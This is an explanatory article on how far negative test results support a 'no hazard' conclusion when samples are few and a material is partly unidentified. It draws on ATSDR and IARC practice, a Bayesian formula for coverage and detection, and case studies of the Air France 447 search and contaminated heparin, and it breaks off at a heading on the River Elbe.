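# Judging whether "no hazard found" means safe when samples are few and the material is partly unknown

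## What the conclusion "no hazard at the measured levels" claims

"No hazard at the measured levels" is a common conclusion in environmental and occupational health. It means that an investigator measured how much of a substance people are exposed to in air, water, soil or food, and found less than the level thought to be safe. Based on this conclusion, a factory may continue operating as before, or a family may keep drinking from its well. The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, and much of its support comes from assumptions rather than measurements.

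### Hazard, exposure, risk and safe level

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with enough of it to be harmed. Exposure is how much of a substance reaches a person, and for how long. Risk is the chance and severity of harm at a given exposure. A bottle of acid in a locked cupboard is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk while the cupboard stays locked.

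The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, calls the distinction between hazard and risk fundamental. *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), an IARC volume on two industrial chemicals, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of how probable cancer is at some level of exposure. IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because low exposure may be widespread and because exposure levels in many populations are undocumented.

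Strictly speaking, "hazard" is the wrong word in "no hazard at the measured levels", because lowering the level of a hazardous substance reduces the risk but not the hazard. Investigators who use the phrase usually mean that the risk at the measured exposure is too small to matter, but a reader may easily think they mean that nothing harmful is present.

A safe level is the exposure below which experts judge harm unlikely. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which assesses the health of people near hazardous waste sites, uses "comparison values" for air, water and soil. Its staff derive them from toxicity studies or studies of exposed people, add a safety margin, and assume daily contact with one contaminant through one medium. Each value applies to exposure lasting up to 14 days, 15 to 364 days, or a year or longer.

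For harm other than cancer, the agency then divides a person's estimated exposure by the matching health guideline. The result is the hazard quotient:

hazard quotient = estimated exposure ÷ health guideline

Below 1, ATSDR considers such harm unlikely. Above 1, its assessors look more closely, but they do not infer that anyone will fall ill, because the guidelines are set below the doses expected to cause harm. A safe level is therefore a cautious human judgement, not the point at which harm begins. In *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee said that one reason to call the number that supplies the margin an "uncertainty factor" is that the older term, "safety factor", suggests absolute safety.

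### Four statements that sound alike

People often run together four statements about a hazard:

- It is absent.
- It is present, but below a harmful level.
- Someone looked for it and did not find it.
- Nobody looked for it.

Investigators can look for a harmful substance and not find it, or never look for it, while the water is making people ill. Both are facts about the investigation, whereas the substance being absent, or present at a harmless level, is a fact about the air or the well.

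A negative result, meaning a test or measurement that found nothing above the level of concern, is often reported as "not detected". According to ATSDR's *Public Health Assessment Guidance Manual*, "not detected" means only that the concentration is between zero and the detection limit, the smallest amount the method can reliably distinguish from zero. A laboratory report with "not detected" on every line is equally consistent with a clean well and a slightly contaminated one.

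Showing that something is absent usually takes a different kind of evidence, which for exposure is sometimes easy to get. ATSDR traces each route from a source of contamination, through the environment, to where and how a group of people could come into contact with it. If one link is missing, for instance because nobody can reach the contaminated soil, the assessors can rule out that route without taking any samples.

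A claim about the hazard itself needs much stronger evidence. IARC (2019) describes evidence as suggesting that an agent does not cause cancer in humans only when several high-quality studies cover the full range of known human exposures and consistently find no link. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, populations and exposures studied, and a very small risk remains possible. When studies are poor, inconsistent or missing, IARC calls the evidence "inadequate", which leaves the question open. Open questions are common. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026) lists 498 of IARC's 1,060 classified agents as "not classifiable".

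"Nobody looked" is the easiest of the four to overlook, because an untested substance does not appear in the table of results. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risk, reports that assessors often leave out chemicals that researchers have barely studied, and that these chemicals then "carry no weight in decision-making". At Superfund sites, the hazardous waste sites in the main US clean-up programme, a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals tends to determine the whole assessment. ATSDR's procedure offers partial protection. Its assessors keep for further study any detected contaminant that has no screening level, but they cannot do this for a substance that the laboratory never tested for.

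### The five premises

In an invented example, a small workshop heats a resin to harden it in moulds. On the resin's safety data sheet, which describes the product's dangers, the supplier names one hazardous ingredient and withholds the identity of another as a trade secret. US rules permit this if the sheet states that the supplier has withheld something, according to a brief on the University of Kentucky website from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. A consultant takes six air samples, and a laboratory measures the named ingredient in each. The highest result is 30 percent of the legal limit for that ingredient, so the consultant reports no hazard at the measured levels.

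That verdict follows from those six numbers only if five premises hold. If any one of them fails, the numbers support only a narrower statement, though this would not mean the workshop is dangerous.

1. **The investigator has identified the material well enough.** If not, the verdict shrinks to the named ingredient, and the fumes as a whole remain unjudged. In the workshop the gap is plain, because the supplier has kept one ingredient secret. Heating may also create compounds that the cold resin never contained, so even a complete list of ingredients could fall short. A correct name can be too coarse as well. Near an electroplating works, the ATSDR manual advises, a test for chromium in the air should distinguish hexavalent from trivalent chromium; the hexavalent form is far more toxic.

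2. **Someone knows a safe level for it.** Without one, the measurement stands but has nothing to be compared with. An old or badly chosen level is harder to notice, since the comparison still produces a reassuring number. OSHA acknowledges that many of its own legal limits are outdated and inadequate. It adopted most of them soon after 1970, largely from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. It also warns that some exposures within the legal limits may still be hazardous. Many substances have no limit at all: the trade magazine ISHN, in *OSHA: chemical exposure standards "Dangerously out of date"* (2015), reported that the limits covered fewer than 500 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce. If another body recommended a limit one-fifth as high for the workshop's ingredient, the highest sample would go from 0.3 times the limit to 1.5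 times, with no change in the air.

3. **The method could have seen a harmful amount.** If it could not, the negative result is empty. Suppose the laboratory's detection limit had been twice the legal limit. Six reports of "not detected" would then fit any concentration from zero up to twice the legal limit. The consultant is on firm ground with the named ingredient, which the laboratory did measure at 30 percent of the limit. The withheld ingredient is another matter, because the samplers may not trap it and the laboratory did not look for it.

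4. **The samples represent the real exposure.** If they do not, what remains is a true statement about six places and times. The ATSDR manual has health assessors ask whether the source was running at full capacity during sampling, and whether the samplers stood where people actually breathe. It warns that a single sample gives only a "snapshot". Timing can defeat even a regular programme. Operators of landfills often measure methane weekly, but the gas can rise or fall sharply within hours, so a dangerous peak can come and go between visits. The consultant may have sampled on quiet days with the doors open, or hung the samplers on a wall far from the worker who leans over the oven.

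5. **Later conditions will resemble the sampled ones.** If they do not, the verdict becomes history. The supplier may change the recipe, the owner may raise the oven temperature, or winter may close the doors. None of this casts doubt on the six measurements. The same problem arises for the past: the ATSDR manual gives the example of a plant that discharged wastewater into a river for 20 years, with monitoring data for only the last five. Production and treatment may have changed in between, and the recent data cannot show what people met before then.

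The consultant's report documents only one of the five premises well, that the laboratory could measure the named ingredient below its limit. Readers have to take the other four largely on trust.

### Three weaknesses that need separate repairs

The workshop lacks data in three ways. There are only six samples, nobody outside the supplier knows everything in the resin, and there may be little published research on what the resin gives off when heated. Each gap undermines a different premise, so each needs its own fix.

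If the consultant took sixty samples instead of six, across different seasons and on both busy and slow days, the results would show much more reliably how the named ingredient varies. More samples would still reveal nothing about the withheld ingredient, because the laboratory would run the same test on each one.

If the supplier disclosed the full recipe, the consultant would know what else to test for. But the six existing results would still cover only the ingredient already named, and the newly disclosed one might have no established safe level. Fuller identification can therefore make the case look worse on paper, because it adds a named substance whose risk nobody can judge. The workshop would be no more dangerous than before, and its owner would have a more accurate list of what remains unknown.

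New toxicity studies would correct the safe level but would not improve the sampling or the identification. They matter because investigators may be tempted to search the literature instead and treat a lack of reported harm as reassurance. Such a search is in effect another test with a negative result. It carries some weight if many researchers have studied the fumes and found no ill effects, but if none have studied them, the search would find no reports of harm even if the fumes were harmful.

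Extensive work on one part of an assessment cannot make up for neglecting another. For example, a thousand careful measurements of one substance cannot rule out a hazard from another that was not measured.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verdict on the workshop can be wrong by declaring a harmful exposure harmless (false reassurance) or by treating a harmless exposure as harmful (false alarm). Writers on regulation usually call these errors false negatives and false positives. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, apply the terms to what regulators did. In a false negative, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. A regulatory false positive means over-regulating a minor risk or regulating one that does not exist.

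The two errors harm different people. False reassurance in the workshop would harm the workers who breathe the fumes. If the illness took years to develop, some of them would have moved on by then, and six low readings on file would make it harder to trace the illness to the resin. A false alarm would fall mainly on the owner, who would pay for an extraction fan or a different resin. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's history of hazards such as asbestos and radiation, describes the same imbalance on a larger scale. The costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the harm from inaction tends to come later and be less clearly distributed. The workshop owner, who pays for the sampling, would bear the expense of a false alarm at once but might never be affected by false reassurance.

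Researchers dispute how often regulators raise false alarms. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They accepted only four: a blight of American corn, swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the irradiation of food. Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that their criteria were questionable and had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". One of the study's categories was "The jury is still out", so the remaining 84 cases cannot all count as proven hazards. The study also covered only cases already called false alarms, so it cannot show what share of all warnings turn out to be false. It is still a good reason to check any list of supposed false alarms case by case before relying on it.

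With only six samples, the consultant can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A rule that required better ventilation whenever any sample exceeded a tenth of the legal limit would catch the 30 percent reading. It would protect the workers if the limit is too lax, but waste the owner's money if the limit is sound. ATSDR limits the consequences of false alarms by working in stages. Its screening levels are deliberately cautious, and a contaminant that exceeds one goes on to closer study, so a false alarm at that stage mostly takes up the assessors' time. An investigator needs more informative evidence to reduce both errors at once, and can calculate before sampling how strongly a negative result would support a finding of no hazard.

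## Working out in advance what a negative result can show

Before taking any air samples, the workshop's consultant could work out how strongly six low readings would suggest that the fumes are harmless. This means comparing how likely such readings would be if the fumes were harmful with how likely they would be if the fumes were harmless. If the two probabilities are almost equal, the readings would be very weak evidence, and the owner may do better to spend the money on something else.

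### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Scientists often repeat that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Read literally, the slogan conflicts with a rule that philosophers call the law of likelihood. Under this rule, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a negative result:

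likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the hazard exists ÷ probability of the result if it does not

Multiplying the odds of a hazard by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 20 percent equals odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth, and a ratio of 0 rules the hazard out.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If a visiting bear leaves visible tracks 90 percent of the time, there is a 10 percent chance of unmarked snow after a visit and a 100 percent chance without one. Someone who had put the chance of a visit at 50 percent should lower it to about 9 percent after seeing unmarked snow.

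Stephens sets three conditions for this kind of reasoning. The person must be uncertain to begin with, the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true, and the person must take into account everything else they know. If a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, unmarked snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. A lack of observed tracks also isn't evidence if nobody looks outside, nor is a lack of known side effects if nobody has looked for them in a drug. Stephens concedes that his argument shows only which way belief should move, not how far.

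The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that finding nothing often lowers a belief only slightly, and that this explains the appeal of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". According to *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober by Strevens (2008), Sober takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence. Sober's main example is an expedition that looks for fossils of an animal intermediate between two living species. Few animals become fossils, and expeditions find few of those. If the expedition had a 1 percent chance of finding a fossil of an intermediate that existed, finding nothing would lower belief in the animal's existence only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

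Sober also discusses a fishing example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls a full net from a lake and finds that every fish in it is longer than ten inches. If shorter fish slip through the mesh, the net would have come up full of long fish whether all the fish in the lake are that long or only half are. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the catch doesn't favour either possibility.

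In both examples, a single failure is little or no evidence of absence, but repeated failures add evidence only in the case of the expeditions. If the animal had existed, a hundred expeditions to different sites, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would all fail only 37 percent of the time, so their combined failure would be real evidence. A hundred casts of the same net would reveal nothing about short fish. The workshop's consultant needs to know whether six air samples are more like the expeditions, where each attempt adds a chance of finding something, or more like the casts, where every attempt misses the same things.

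### Weak arguments and fallacious ones

"This drug is safe, because no tests found toxic effects" can be a good argument or a poor one, depending on the tests. Logic textbooks usually list this kind of argument, the "argument from ignorance", as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued instead that some of these arguments have the same structure as ordinary scientific reasoning, and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

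Three numbers determine how good it is: the prior probability that the drug is toxic, the test's sensitivity (how often it comes out positive for a toxic drug), and its selectivity (how often it comes out negative for a harmless one). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

P(harmless after a negative) = selectivity × (1 − prior) ÷ [selectivity × (1 − prior) + (1 − sensitivity) × prior]

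With a prior of 50 percent, a sensitivity of 70 percent and a selectivity of 95 percent, a negative result makes the drug 76 percent likely to be harmless, while a positive result would make it 93 percent likely to be toxic. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) explain in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that, with a 50 percent prior, positive results are more convincing than negative ones whenever a test that beats chance has higher selectivity than sensitivity, as many clinical tests do.

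Oaksford and Hahn also ran an experiment in which people judged arguments in short dialogues. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and 50 tests more convincing than one. They were also more easily convinced when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion. The experiment covered only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues repeated it with 73 people and four new topics, and varied the reliability of the source instead of the number of tests. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Positive and negative arguments differed much less, averaging 4.53 and 4.27.

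These results show that people's confidence changes in the directions Bayes' theorem predicts, but not that it changes by the right amount. Fifty tests justify more confidence than one only if the later tests could catch what the first one missed.

A second experiment by Hahn and colleagues addressed this more directly by studying "epistemic closure", the degree to which a body of information would contain a fact if the fact were true. A railway timetable is meant to list every stop, so if a station is missing, the train almost certainly does not stop there. A newspaper archive is a much poorer guide to whether two countries have signed a secret treaty. The 72 students who took part drew firmer conclusions from timetables than from newspapers.

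Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, similarly requires for health claims that the available information be complete and that someone have searched it thoroughly. During Britain's BSE ("mad cow disease") epidemic in the 1980s, the public heard that it could keep eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease spread to humans. Such diseases take years to produce symptoms. In the early months there would have been no human cases whether or not beef was dangerous, so their absence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

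Cummings draws too strong a conclusion from another example, an imagined trial in which 10,000 people take a new drug and a panel of experts finds no evidence of harm. Cummings thinks the panel can safely conclude that the drug causes none. But if the drug seriously injured one patient in 100,000, there would be about a 90 percent chance that nobody in the trial was injured. The result is strong evidence against a common side effect but almost no evidence against a rare one. To calculate the strength of a negative result, one first has to specify the hazard.

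### Can the strength of a negative result be objective?

Strevens accepts that absence of evidence is evidence of a kind, but doubts that it is objective evidence. Everyone agrees that the probability of finding no fossil is about 1 if the intermediate animal never existed. If it did exist, the probability depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its remains might have turned to stone, and whether they ended up where the expedition dug, and experts can reasonably disagree about all of these. A discovery avoids this problem because nobody can find a fossil of an animal that never lived.

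Strevens argues that it does not help much to agree that a failed search counts against the animal's existence "to some degree". Without a figure for that degree, scientists cannot tell whether the animal probably never existed or they have not looked hard enough. He offers this as an interpretation of what statisticians mean by the slogan, and admits that the view may go "a little too far". On this view, no amount of fruitless searching could count as scientific evidence unless the search covered every possible place.

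The objection is only partly right for laboratory tests. A chemist can add a known amount of a substance to clean samples and count how often the method finds it, and a sceptical colleague can repeat the experiment. This gives an agreed probability of detection for the substances on the test list. No similar experiment can measure the probability that the harmful substance is on the list, so it makes sense to give the two probabilities separate symbols.

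Sometimes an investigator has no test results, only a search for reasons to worry that turned up none. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, proved that such a failure counts against a hypothesis under four conditions:

- The searcher is unsure how many good arguments for the hypothesis exist.
- The more there are, the more probable the hypothesis is.
- The more there are, the smaller the chance of having found none.
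- For someone who knew how many there were, having found none would add nothing.

The third condition fails if nobody has searched.

Eva and Hartmann themselves raise the obvious objection that the reasoning also works in reverse. If the lack of a good argument that the fumes are harmful is a reason to think them safe, the lack of a good argument that they are safe is a reason to think them harmful. They agree that considering only one side usually means ignoring part of the evidence. They defend doing so only in special cases, such as claims that something exists, where there may be no independent arguments against the claim. The resin fumes are not such a case, because a long study of exposed workers who stayed healthy would be an argument for safety. An investigator therefore has to count the absence of such a study too.

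### The formula

The calculation for the workshop uses four quantities:

- *p*, the probability before testing that the fumes contain a hazard at a harmful level
- *c*, the coverage: the probability that such a hazard, if there is one, is of a kind and in a place that the testing addresses at all
- *d*, the detection probability: the probability that one test finds a hazard that it does address
- *n*, the number of tests, all of them negative

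For simplicity, we assume that the tests never give false alarms and that each has its own chance of finding a covered hazard, independent of the others.

Suppose that the hazard exists. With probability 1 − *c* the tests do not address it, and all of them will be negative however many there are. With probability *c* they do address it. Each test then misses with probability 1 − *d*, and all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. Adding the two routes gives the chance of missing a real hazard:

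*m* = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)^*n*

If there is no hazard, every test is negative with probability 1, so *m* is also the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a hazard remains after *n* negative tests:

P(hazard after *n* negatives) = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.2, *c* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.3, then after five tests *m* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^5, or about 0.334. The remaining probability is 0.0669 ÷ 0.8669, or 7.7 percent.

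| Negative tests | Chance of missing a real hazard (*m*) | Probability that a hazard remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 0.334 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.223 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.201 | 4.8% |
| No limit | 0.200 | 4.8% |

The first five tests lower the probability by about 12 percentage points and the next five by less than 3. All further tests combined, even thousands, lower it by only another half a point.

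### Why more samples of the same kind stop helping

The probability stops falling because the number of tests appears in only one of the two terms of *m*. As *n* grows, *c*(1 − *d*)^*n* shrinks towards zero and 1 − *c* stays where it was. The lowest probability that testing can reach is:

floor = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*)

With the numbers above, the floor is 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or 4.8 percent. A more sensitive method would reach it in fewer tests but would not lower it. All the doubt that remains at the floor concerns hazards the tests never addressed, such as the ingredient that the workshop's supplier keeps secret, so more samples of the same kind cannot remove that doubt.

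Spending money on better coverage can do more than spending it on extra tests to lower the probability that a hazard is present despite negative results. If the supplier disclosed the recipe and the laboratory added the new ingredient to its tests, coverage might rise from 0.8 to 0.95. Five tests would then bring the probability down to 5.0 percent, slightly lower than with ten tests at the original coverage, and ten would bring it to 1.9 percent. Investigators of chemical mixtures can estimate coverage partly from how much of the material they have identified.

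The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when searchers overestimate coverage. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for a month for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French investigators then asked a team of search analysts for a new map of where the wreck might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team represented the possible locations by 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This probability plays the same role as *m*. In 2011 a search guided by the new map found the wreck within a week.

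The ships had passed within range of the wreck two years earlier. Stone writes in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the listening search covered the wreck's location and would very probably have found working beacons, but it could not detect a silent wreck. The team had suspected that the beacons had failed and gave the investigators two maps, one for working beacons and one for broken ones. Stone now thinks a single calculation covering both possibilities would have been better.

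Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an area has a 50 percent chance of containing the wreck and that ships listening there would detect working beacons 90 percent of the time. If the beacons are certain to be working, silence lowers the chance that the wreck is there to 9 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that both beacons are dead, silence lowers it only to 22 percent. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) points out that searchers who ruled out the area because it had already been searched would never have found the plane.

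A small chance of a shared failure can also undermine a lot of agreeing evidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They added a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90 percent chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95 percent. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers it, because a long unanimous run is a sign of bias.

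In the workshop formula, the probability levels off without reversing because the formula assumes tests with no false alarms, which always come back negative in a harmless workshop. Real instruments do give false alarms. A working instrument that gave one false alarm per 20 samples on average would produce 60 negatives in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so after such a run the consultant ought to check that the instrument was working.

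### When the inputs are guesses

An obvious complaint about the formula is that nobody has measured *p* or *c*. The complaint is fair, and the answer depends heavily on both. The table gives the probability that a hazard remains after ten negative tests, with *d* still at 0.3:

| Probability before testing (*p*) | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.8 | *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
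| 50% | 34.0% | 18.2% | 7.1% |

The results range from 0.4 to 34 percent, even though every cell uses the same ten tests. A consultant who reported "5.3 percent" without stating the inputs would be presenting a guess as a measurement. Welsh similarly points out, in discussing the Air France analysis, that Bayesian methods account only for the uncertainties the analyst chooses to include.

Some conclusions do not depend on *p*. An owner who starts with a 5 percent probability of a hazard and a worker who starts with 50 percent will still reach very different probabilities after testing. But if they accept the same *c* and *d*, they must agree that ten negative tests divide the odds of a hazard by about 4.5. They must also agree that no number of negative tests can divide the odds by more than 1 ÷ (1 − *c*), which is five when coverage is 0.8.

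Without knowing *c*, the consultant can still say that if the hazard is one the tests address, the chance that all ten missed it is 0.7^10, or 2.8 percent. This figure applies only to the listed substances, and they could defend it to a sceptic with laboratory records. Investigators who do not know *d* can still use a run of negative results to put an upper bound on how often something goes wrong.

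A consultant who is unsure about *c* can use its average value, because *m* changes linearly with *c*. Someone who thinks 0.6 and 1 are equally likely gets the same answer as someone who is certain of 0.8. An average value of *d* is less reliable. Suppose each test would find half of the covered hazards 55 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. The average is still 0.3, but ten negative tests leave a 9.9 percent probability that a hazard is present, instead of 5.3 percent, because all ten tests will often miss the hard-to-find hazards. Samples that share a flaw cause a similar problem. If the consultant takes all six on one quiet afternoon with the doors open, they may all miss a hazard for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one sample.

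The formula is perhaps most useful in reverse, before anyone pays for sampling. Suppose the owner starts at 20 percent and wants to get below 5 percent. With *c* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.3, that takes 13 negative tests. No number of tests would get the owner below 1 percent at that coverage, because that requires coverage of at least 96 percent. The consultant would struggle to defend coverage that high with one ingredient still secret, and should ask the supplier for the recipe before ordering more samples.

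## Finding out what the material is and how much stays unidentified

In the workshop case, the laboratory measured the one ingredient the supplier had named. To raise coverage, the consultant must identify what else is in the fumes, or test the fumes as a whole without identifying everything in them. Chemists can do both to some extent and estimate how much they have missed.

### Listed chemicals and unlisted ones

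In targeted analysis, a chemist decides in advance which chemicals to look for. The laboratory runs a pure sample of each through an instrument and records how long the chemical takes to pass through a separating column and the masses of its molecules and their fragments. The chemist then looks for the same pattern in the test sample and calculates the amount from the strength of the signal.

The report gives a concentration or "not detected" for each chemical on its list. A clean report is good evidence about every listed chemical, down to its detection limit, but it doesn't change the odds that an unlisted poison is present (its likelihood ratio is 1). The list can also omit a chemical because the people who drew it up had incomplete information. After the 2014 Elk River spill in West Virginia, the company responsible was late to disclose one ingredient.

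In non-targeted analysis, the chemist records whatever signals the instrument can detect, then tries to identify the chemicals that produced them. Chemists often start with suspect screening, which compares the signals with a long list of chemicals that might be present.

Laboratories that test food packaging need both methods. Plastics contain many substances that nobody added on purpose, such as impurities and the breakdown products of additives. Kato and Conte-Junior (2021), in *Safety of Plastic Food Packaging*, report that most substances that pass from packaging into food are unknown. Chemists use targeted methods for the substances they can predict from the recipe and non-targeted methods for the rest. Testing the workshop's fumes requires the same combination.

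Detecting a chemical's signal is much easier than identifying the chemical. In *In Vitro Bioassay Evidence for Chemical Mixture Propagation from the Environment* (2026), Escher, Scholze and colleagues prepared 16 extracts from water, fish, milk and human blood, which gave thousands of signals. Suspect screening matched 547 of these to likely chemicals, but the team could identify only 63 beyond doubt and estimate amounts for 45. They used the 24 found in at least three types of sample for the rest of the study.

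Non-targeted analysis also misses some substances. Before a sample reaches the instrument, chemists extract the substances of interest and discard the rest. The method that Escher and colleagues used leaves out metals and loses some of the chemicals that dissolve best in fat. A non-targeted result with no worrying signals therefore covers only the substances that remain after extraction and that the instrument can detect.

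### Contaminated heparin

Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how a harmful contaminant can pass every required test. Manufacturers extract it mostly from pig intestines, and its structure varies so much that chemists cannot fully map it. Regulators therefore used to judge it mainly by how strongly it slowed clotting. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019), in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, explain that this test was flawed because it relied on the assumption that contamination would make a batch too weak to pass.

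In early January 2008, US health agencies began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed. Within about two days, investigators suspected heparin made by Baxter, and about three weeks later they confirmed the connection. They needed until mid-March, and help from outside scientists, to find out what was wrong with the drug.

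The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate comes from animal cartilage and is a common dietary supplement. Someone had apparently added extra sulfate groups to it, which made it behave like heparin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2008) reported that the contaminant made up about 2 to 50 percent of the active ingredient in some samples. The likely motive was money, since the contaminant cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin, according to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012).

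Because the contaminant also slows clotting, adulterated batches could pass the clotting test used to measure potency, and repeating that test would only have produced more passes. Nelson (2008) told a congressional hearing that the standard tests required of both the ingredient's producer and the drug's manufacturer did not detect the contaminant. The harm came through a different process. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* explains that the contaminant triggers the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and can make blood pressure fall sharply.

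Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think millions of US patients likely received contaminated heparin in 2007 and 2008. US companies recalled at least 11 drug products and 72 medical devices, and eight other countries also had recalls, according to Pew. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths associated with the drug and 785 reports of serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues put the associated deaths in North America at more than 100. GAO reports that the FDA could not link any individual death to the contaminant, because the data were limited and the patients' existing illnesses might have been the cause.

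Chemists could not tell how dangerous a given batch was just from knowing what the contaminant was. At one Brazilian hospital, the heparin contained about 5 percent of the contaminant, yet no patient had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure. Laboratory tests showed that this material could not start the harmful process. The hospital's researchers suspect that it had lost some sulfate groups during transport or storage.

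Regulators have since added tests of heparin's chemical identity. One is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on a molecule's structure. NMR can detect the contaminant at about 0.5 percent, and a newer separation method can detect it at 0.1 percent or less. Devlin and colleagues warn that tests chosen mainly to catch one known contaminant may protect poorly against the next. NMR is a partial exception, since an unfamiliar substance may also disturb the 16 peaks that chemists expect from heparin. Devlin and colleagues see promise in comparing a sample's whole pattern with a library of patterns, which would not require anyone to guess the next contaminant.

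### Comparing the measured effect with the explained effect

The clotting test did have one advantage over a list of chemicals, because it responded to everything in the sample that affected clotting, including substances nobody had identified. Its weakness was that it measured the effect doctors wanted from the drug. Toxicologists apply the same idea to unwanted effects by exposing living cells to a whole sample and measuring, for example, whether it triggers a stress response or activates a hormone receptor. They can then calculate how much of the effect comes from chemicals they have identified. They call this iceberg modelling because those chemicals often explain only a small part of the effect.

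The calculation has five steps:

1. **Test the whole sample.** The laboratory extracts the chemicals from the water, doses cells with the extract at a range of strengths, and finds the strength that produces a small fixed effect, usually 10 percent of the maximum. It expresses this as an enrichment: 10 means that the chemicals had to be ten times as concentrated as in the original water.
2. **Convert the result into an equivalent concentration.** The laboratory tests a well-studied reference chemical on the same cells. Dividing the concentration of the reference that produces the 10 percent effect by the sample's enrichment gives the amount of reference chemical that would act as strongly as the water.
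3. **Find the relative potency of each identified chemical.** This is the concentration of the reference that produces the 10 percent effect, divided by the concentration of the identified chemical that does so. A chemical with a relative potency of 0.01 is a hundredth as potent as the reference.
4. **Predict the effect of the identified chemicals.** Multiply each one's concentration in the water by its relative potency, and add up the results.
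5. **Divide the prediction by the measurement.**

share explained = sum of (concentration × relative potency) ÷ measured equivalent concentration

Suppose the reference chemical produces the 10 percent effect at 100 nanograms per litre, and the river water produces it at an enrichment of 10 (these numbers are invented). The water then acts like 10 nanograms per litre of the reference. Chemists have identified two chemicals in the water. One is present at 20 nanograms per litre with a relative potency of 0.01, so it contributes 0.2. The other is present at 500 nanograms per litre with a relative potency of 0.0002, so it contributes 0.1. Together they account for 0.3 of the 10, or 3 percent. The unidentified fraction, the share of the effect that no identified chemical accounts for, is 97 percent.

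In this example, the more abundant chemical contributes less of the effect. The unidentified fraction of a material can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by weight or by effect. A supplier who discloses 99 percent of a resin by weight may still have left out the ingredient that contributes most to the effect.

Step 4 assumes that the chemicals' effects simply add up. If the chemicals strengthened one another's effects, a large gap could appear even if every chemical had been identified. Escher and colleagues tested this by mixing their 24 chemicals in the proportions found in the samples. The 14 mixtures, with 3 to 17 components each, had effects close to those predicted. Interactions among the known chemicals therefore probably don't explain the gap, but this test can't show how the unidentified ones behave.

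### The River Elbe

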